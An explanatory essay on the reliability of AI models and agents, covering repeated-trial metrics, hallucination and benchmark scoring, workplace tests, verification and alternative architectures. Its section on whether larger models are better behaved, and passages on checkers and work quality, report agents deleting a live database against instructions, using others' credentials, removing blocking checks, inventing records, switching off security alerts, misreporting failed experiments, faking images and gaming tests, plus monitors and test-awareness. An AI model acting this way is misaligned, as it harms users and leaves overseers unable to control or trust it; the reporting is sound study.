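A fleet has to drive very far to encounter rare situations. If something happens once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that a fleet will not have met it after 271 million miles. Driving ten times as far lowers that chance to 7%, but for an event ten times rarer it is still 76%. Simulation can supply some of the missing cases if engineers think of them. But freeway construction is not that rare, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a fix meant to prevent it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under federal investigation involving stopped school buses also came after an update that was supposed to prevent them.

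Scale therefore narrows the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, especially when it brings more varied data, but the gains shrink and some failures hardly change. Size alone leaves most of the gap on attackers' inputs, and adversarial training narrows it but requires very large resources. The critics' third premise, that scale does not remove some kinds of failure, is strongest for attacks and for rare situations that the training data cover poorly. The premise is still about current training methods, since different data or a different way of training may fix faults that scaling does not.

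## How reliable are today's language models and agents?

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A company that used it for the same job every night would have at least one failure in just over half of all weeks.

To measure dependable success, researchers give an agent each task k times and count only the tasks it completes every time. If p is its chance of completing a given task, the result is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks, known as pass^k. (Pass@k, by contrast, requires only one success.) Agents with the same average success can have very different values of pass^k, depending on how their failures are spread:

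| How the agent performs | Average success | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% chance on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Certain on nine tenths of the tasks, hopeless on the rest | 90% | 90% |

### Failures that repeat

Failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models three times on each of 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%). Three of its five failures were on one task, which it never completed. If the five failures had been randomly distributed across the runs, the chance of any task failing all three times would have been about 0.5%.

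One reason is that a model's parameters stay the same from one attempt to the next, so a model that lacks a fact or misreads a rule will probably make the same mistake again. Models from different companies can even share a misunderstanding. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, agents had to apply a business's policies. When models from two developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

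Some repeated failures come from errors in the test. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly will fail it every time. In their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24.

Retrying or taking a majority vote does little to fix a failure that repeats. A user with a recurring job can find such failures by testing the agent beforehand, but someone with a new task every day can't.

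Developers have begun to publish results from repeated trials. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never answered the other questions correctly, to 92.5%, if it answered each of them correctly four times out of five. The 62.5% would matter more than the average to an analyst, unless they checked every figure.

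### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model can also fail by declining to answer, which is usually less harmful than giving a wrong answer that looks right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how the balance between avoidance and error had changed. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, with 15 wordings for each kind of question. The researchers classified responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong.

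Larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 55 right, avoids 5 and gets 40 wrong. A user of the successor gets more correct answers, but also twice as many wrong ones.

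The models were also not reliable at any level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. In these tests, a model's success on a hard problem was not a good reason to trust it with an easy one, though people naturally would. People asked to check the answers often missed errors on the difficult questions.

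The paper's title overstates its results. Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidant both deliberate refusals and responses that failed to answer the question, as an early model might by rambling. Some of the decline in avoidance therefore came from newer models failing to answer less often, rather than from a loss of caution. The newer models were also less sensitive to how a question was worded, which is a gain in reliability.

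These models are now outdated. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples of the same problems in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common a problem is. Reasoning has since removed some of the mistakes on easy questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The related reasoning model R1 spells out the word and reliably counts one D.

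Mistakes that are hard to notice have lasted longer. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 2026 test built from long office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks.

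Chatbots still get even short factual questions wrong. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website. Voters who need to ask about a deadline are unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong.

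### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the usual way of scoring models then preserves them.

Their statistical argument is easiest to follow with facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. A network can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it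 names a date anyway, it has one chance in 365 of being right, so it will hallucinate on about 20% of the questions.

A pretrained model does name a date, because it has learned to continue text the way text usually continues, and obituaries and biographies state birthdays plainly. More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it repeats some of the rare facts but also adds new people who appear only once.

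The general version of the argument links writing to judging. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. Suppose that this judge faces an even mixture of valid statements and errors. Then, approximately,

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

If the model can only guess which statements are valid, it misjudges half of them, and nearly everything it writes on the subject will be wrong. The exact formula subtracts two corrections. The first is small when possible errors far outnumber valid answers, as they do for birthdays, and the second is small when the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

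This proof doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so the same limit would apply to a different kind of network trained to match the same text. But hallucination is not inevitable for AI systems in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator, could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would be a very poor model of language.

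Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Guessing on these tests can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Consider two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the cautious one says "I don't know". The other guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. With one point for each correct answer and none for "I don't know", their scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

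| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose awarding one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to say "I don't know" and score zero. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Stating the threshold in the question would let the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when asked about a drug dose.

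The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under most current scoring rules. Measuring how much of today's hallucination comes from those rules would take an experiment in which developers trained otherwise identical models under different rules. Developers can also reward caution in their own training, however public benchmarks are scored. Some of the voting answers were merely out of date, which suggests another cause.

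### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
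| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5, the same as chance, and its user can't tell which answers to check. The combined measure, called the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) over the tasks.

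Besides the 26 airline tasks, the agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the software allowed, the researchers switched off the random choice of tokens, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also tried five rewordings of each task and made the tools fail at random 20% of the time.

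Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated, especially Claude, and broke fewer rules. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many still did worse when the request was reworded. Discrimination, the ability of models to tell their successes from their failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse at it.

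Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run of a task but in a different order, and they often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can attempt a task in more ways.

Part of this comes from the measure itself, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Weak models can therefore look consistent. If an agent's success rate *p* on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its score for consistent outcomes, (2*p* − 1)², falls from 0.64 to 0, although the agent has become far more useful. The formula also means that consistency can't lag indefinitely if accuracy keeps rising. An agent with an average accuracy of 95% must score at least 0.81, and one with 99% at least 0.96, however its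 failures are spread across tasks. But higher accuracy won't by itself enable an agent to identify which of its answers are still wrong.

The study covers two benchmarks, one very small, and runs each with a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). An AI model judged the rule-breaking and may have made mistakes. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the test.

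The lag matters more when a model acts on its own output than when a person checks it first. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work well with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If the same assistant can issue refunds or delete files unsupervised, each failure reaches a customer. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

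### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each piece of work by the share of requirements it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

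Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average score of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The score also doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements they missed may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An employee who didn't check the set-up might have published the result.

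In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest, yet met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

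The failure on every task makes models look less capable than they are, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered and keeps those they still fail. By October, it had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try, and it had partly automated that work.

AI agents still complete only a small share of freelance projects acceptably, but that share is growing fast. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a fixed set of 240 paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept each result as at least equal to a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's share of acceptable projects rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent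 of freelance jobs* puts the time between the two results at under eight months.

### Are larger models better behaved?

An agent can be skilled enough for a task and still be unreliable because it lies about its progress or does things nobody authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The newer version was therefore worse in a way that matters a great deal to users. But OpenAI found the problem before release, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

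Anthropic's results count against the idea that such failures grow with scale. IT之家 lists the scores of four recent Claude models on automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The largest model's score was about 16% lower than the smallest's. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more likely to realise they are being tested. Their lower scores may be due to that awareness or to a real improvement in behaviour.

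Models' awareness of being tested can distort results in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that behave well only when watched would be expected to show the opposite pattern. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. This gives Anthropic's ranking some support, though the rates of misbehaviour remain uncertain.

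Fixed tests also miss failures that nobody thought to look for, so OpenAI has other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. In a case from ordinary use, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent misinterpreted this as covering security alerts too and switched them off.

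### When a checker makes up for errors

A model that is usually wrong can still be part of a dependable system if a separate checker reliably rejects its mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the checker accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, and the user sees only accepted answers. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of having a verified answer is above 99%, even though the model is no more accurate on each attempt.

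In the most striking example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for a person to read in a reasonable time, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. The number of false steps Claude tried along the way doesn't matter, because a single one in the final version would have made the check fail.

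OpenAI also relied on computer checking in September for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Because the agents make errors, without a checker they would have left people with far more wrong proofs than anyone could sort through.

This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and when the check rarely accepts a wrong answer. Formal proofs meet both conditions. So do factoring a large number, since anyone can multiply the factors to check them, and making a timetable that must satisfy stated rules. A person still has to confirm that the computer is checking the right thing. The proof checker Lean, for example, verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but mathematicians must make sure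 that this statement is the conjecture they meant to prove and not something weaker.

Compilers and tests catch only some of the errors in software. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests don't include. The studies of reward hacking found that agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

When the checker makes mistakes, the advantage can shrink quickly. If only 1% of attempts are right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. No program can conclusively check design, legal advice or research, and another AI model is a doubtful substitute. The Remote Labor Index team tried AI judges, and The Decoder reports that they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. The judges ranked the models correctly but struggled to open and inspect the work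 in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, which a judge could have discovered only by opening the flawed 3D model. Models can also share blind spots of the kind Toloka found, so a second model may accept an error because it would have made the same one.

Agents' actions need to be checked before they happen, because some, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo. Anthropic uses monitors to block some actions by its internal agents as they happen. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that these monitors stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents made errors, since the monitors may have missed harmful actions and blocked harmless ones.

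When a person has to check an unreliable agent's work, whether the agent is worth using depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking takes ten minutes and the person redoes every failure, the average is 40 minutes per task, a saving of a third. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 70, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the average with 40-minute checks would fall to 46 minutes, most of it spent confirming that the agent was right.

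## Would a different architecture do better?

In March 2026 Marcus wrote that, after the disappointing models at Meta and xAI, the field might finally turn to the neurosymbolic AI and world models he had recommended in 2020. But these alternatives may have the same problem or a worse one. Diminishing returns in one architecture favour another only if the other does better at the scale where people will use it.

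One way a different architecture could do better is to reach every level of loss with, say, half the compute. That would be a one-time gain, equal to about five months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. After that, returns would diminish exactly as before.

A better scaling exponent is worth much more, because the advantage grows with scale. Suppose that reducible loss R falls with compute C as follows, with C counted in units of one small experiment:

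old design: R = 1/C^0.10

new design: R = 2/C^0.15

At 1,000 units the old design is better, with a reducible loss of 0.50 against 0.71. At a million units both are at about 0.25, and at a billion the new design is better, with 0.09 against 0.13. A researcher who compared them only in small experiments would reject the design that does better at scale. A design can also do well in a small demonstration and then fall behind as it grows.

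The last possibility is that a different architecture has a higher ceiling. It might, for example, acquire abilities that a language model could not acquire at any size, or avoid mistakes that a language model would make at any size. It could not have a higher ceiling on text prediction, because all networks that predict the same text share the same irreducible loss.

### How much has architecture mattered so far?

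Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It processes one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which gives it direct access to every earlier token in its input.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and fitted a power law to each. Reducible loss fell as 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformer and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute in FLOP. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gap was about 77-fold. The fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the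 LSTM would do better, but this crossing point is an extrapolation because the smallest runs used for the fit were far larger.

Most other improvements barely changed the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements to the transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, had found that changes in exponents contributed almost nothing.

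The experiments were tiny, which limits what we can conclude from them. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight old GPUs. Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM, but those levels are tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest run. The estimated total gain from all the changes is 3,360-fold, but it would be 485-fold if the true difference between the exponents were a quarter smaller, and almost 36,000-fold if it were a quarter larger. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

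Most attempts to improve on the transformer in the years after 2017 scaled worse than the original. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not the best at every size. Between the same two sizes, loss fell by 8.4% for the plain transformer and 2.7% for the Performer, which approximates attention to reduce computation. The Evolved Transformer roughly matched the plain one at the smallest size but fell behind at the largest.

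Such rankings can mislead when a design is hard to scale well. The Switch Transformer had one of the worst slopes, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it poorly. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few parts of a large network. Mixtures of experts have since become common in leading models, and Gundlach and colleagues credit them with roughly halving the compute needed.

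Recurrent networks have also come back in improved forms. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern descendant of the LSTM with a standard transformer in 672 training runs, with up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length, so the same compute can train a larger xLSTM. Among models sized to make the best use of their compute, the two designs had about the same loss at equal size, so the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation, not from getting more out of each parameter. The team includes the xLSTM's developers, and the comparison was with a Llama 2-style transformer from 2023, without a mixture of experts.

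*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines transformer and recurrent layers. Transformers have trouble tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable while a program runs. Recurrent layers can do this, but they are poor at copying and recalling long passages because their memory has a fixed size. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones and trained the hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the original transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, and matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer.

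In smaller runs that differed only in architecture, the two designs had statistically indistinguishable exponents. The mixed network had a smaller data penalty, with a constant B of 83.7 in the Chinchilla formula against 94.9. That is only 12% lower, but because the exponent is just 0.22, the other design would need about 1.8 times as much text to match it. Merrill and colleagues project savings of 1.3-fold for models with 1 billion parameters and 1.9-fold at 70 billion. However, the margin of error on their forecast for the difference in loss at 10²² FLOP includes zero.

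Some changes may improve the exponent as well. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made transformers deeper partway through training. A network tends to learn simple patterns first, so extra layers may be more useful later. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as their best version at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project that it would need 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵.

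In the paper, one of these models matched a version of GPT-3 while using about 20 times less compute. The new design can't account for most of that reduction, because a standard transformer trained by the same team with the same budget would have been only 1.8 times less efficient. The rest presumably comes from better data and other improvements since 2020.

How well an architecture scales also depends on the data. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites experiments with an artificial language built from nested parts. In them, convolutional networks, which are usually used for images, scaled faster than transformers because their structure matched the language's. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent using only the statistics of real text. The predictions agreed with results from two styles of transformer,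 but this doesn't show that a very different network would follow the same curve.

Architecture can therefore matter a lot, as it did in 2017. But the improvements measured since then are mostly savings of about twofold, and they come from modifying the transformer or combining it with something else. Developers have already adopted some of these changes. Merrill and colleagues list several large models that mix attention and recurrence, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The critics have more radical changes in mind.

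### Neurosymbolic systems

Marcus's proposal is meant to address failures outside the training data, like those of the networks that learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones. A symbolic program can contain the rule "output = input". Because "input" is a variable that stands for any number, the rule works for odd numbers even if the program has been given no odd examples.

The difficulty is finding the rules. People can write them down for arithmetic or geometry, but not for recognising a face. A computer could instead search for rules that fit the examples, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 possible operations at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion candidates. In a typical neurosymbolic system, a neural network therefore picks out promising options, and the symbolic part works out their consequences exactly.

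AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is one of the clearest successes. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A symbolic engine deduces everything that follows from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine runs again. On 30 past problems, GPT-4 alone solved none, the symbolic engine alone solved 14, and AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average for a gold medallist.

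The language model was a small transformer, trained on 100 million theorems and proofs that a program had generated. The rules covered only one branch of mathematics. Since then, developers have combined far larger networks with more general symbolic software, including for the computer-checked proofs of 2026. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for tasks that lack a complete set of rules, such as office work.

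### World models that predict abstractions

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks they lack a good model of the physical world and of the effects of actions. They also need far more experience than people do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida required of its author with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The comparison somewhat understates people's experience, because a learner driver has already spent about 16 years seeing and moving about.

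LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will flutter, which is impossible and useless. JEPA has one network that compresses each scene into a list of numbers, called a representation, and another that predicts the representation of a hidden or future part of the scene. The error is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the system can ignore the leaves and still keep track of a car.

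This allows training to fail in a new way. If the first network gives every scene the same representation, prediction becomes perfect but the system learns nothing. Researchers prevent this with extra training techniques, such as taking the target from a slowly changing copy of the network.

The system predicts the representation that each of several possible actions would lead to, then takes the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, had about a billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of video. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues then trained it on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

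That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving a cup takes only seconds. Transformer notes that planning of this kind is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, by breaking them into smaller and smaller steps. No published result shows this working. No scaling law allows a comparison with language models either, because distances between representations can't be compared with a loss on text.

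V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. LeCun mainly changes what the network has to predict. If he is right, the problem is the training task and the data, and engineers could keep much of the current network design.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, also criticizes language models. He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained on human text will struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mostly from their own actions, over years instead of in short conversations, with rewards from their environment. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice.

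Learning from experience addresses the complaint that a language model stops learning when its training ends. It could also remove the limit set by the supply of text, because an agent can always produce more experience.

The best evidence still comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2018, started with the rules of chess and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. It trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

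Chess has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, but most work has neither. If each trial took a day, as testing an advertisement might, a single agent would need 120,000 years to complete 44 million trials. It could learn from fewer trials if it had a good world model to practise in, which is why the two proposals often go together. But a reward taken from the real world can be the wrong one. For example, a health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might learn to recommend drugs that slow the heart.

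Language models already learn by reinforcement after pretraining, so the dispute is partly about whether to start with human data. Sutton and Silver expect the head start from human text to matter less as agents gain experience. So far, nobody has trained an agent without human data to do as wide a range of tasks as a chatbot can.

### Small recursive networks

An ordinary network with 24 layers performs 24 steps of computation on each input, however hard the problem is. A language model can get more steps by writing out its reasoning, but this is slow and uses more tokens. A recursive network runs the same few layers repeatedly, improving its answer each time, so a very small network can do a lot of computation.

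Researchers have tested the idea on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorised answers should not help. Guan Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 40% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of those puzzles and 8% of the puzzles in the harder second version.

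The small networks outscored many language models with thousands of times as many parameters, but not all of them. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 76% on the first version in December 2024, at a far higher cost per puzzle. The small networks were also trained on the example grids of the test puzzles and could only solve puzzles of this kind. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of its score. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer.

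Researchers have since applied recursion to language, though only in models of modest size. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a recursive model with a billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train. On reasoning tests, it was competitive with open models two to seven times its size. But it was trained on question-answer pairs instead of ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to recursion.

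Controlled comparisons are less encouraging. In one that Chen and colleagues cite, looping the same layers worked about as well as using separate layers on reasoning tasks but much worse on memorisation. This makes sense if a network stores what it memorises in its parameters, since reusing parameters leaves less room for facts. In another, more looping always made results worse when the total depth was the same and the balance of model size and data was the best available. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, looping alone did not improve the exponent. Increasing the number of loops during training helped, but separate layers did slightly better.

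Looping was most useful when text was scarce. With only 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, more loops reduced overfitting because they add computation without adding parameters that can memorise. The looped models matched the best standard transformer with 2.2 times less compute. Looping could therefore become more useful than it is today if the supply of text becomes the main limit on language models. However, this evidence comes from a dataset millions of times smaller than the stock of public text.

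### Who was right about hybrids?

Defenders of scaling usually answer these proposals with Sutton's bitter lesson, which applies most directly to rules written by hand. Transformer describes how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. The lesson is a weaker objection to world models and learning from experience, which also improve with data and compute. Sutton himself believes in scale but rejects language models in favour of reinforcement learning.

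Their other answer is that the transformer has kept improving. Several of these proposals date from when pretraining seemed to have stalled, but the losses published in 2026 show that it had not. An alternative now has to overtake a design that gets better every few months and thousands of engineers know how to train. A better architecture could therefore go unnoticed, especially if its advantage appears only in runs that nobody will pay for.

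Existing systems also now include much of what the critics wanted. A language model asked to multiply two 12-digit numbers can write a short program, run it and report an exact answer. The program manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as Marcus recommended. Coding agents use compilers and tests, and the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 relied on a proof checker whose rules people wrote by hand.

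Marcus can fairly cite this as support for his view. He has argued since 2018 that deep learning should be supplemented rather than abandoned, and systems have become most dependable where an exact symbolic component can reject the network's mistakes.

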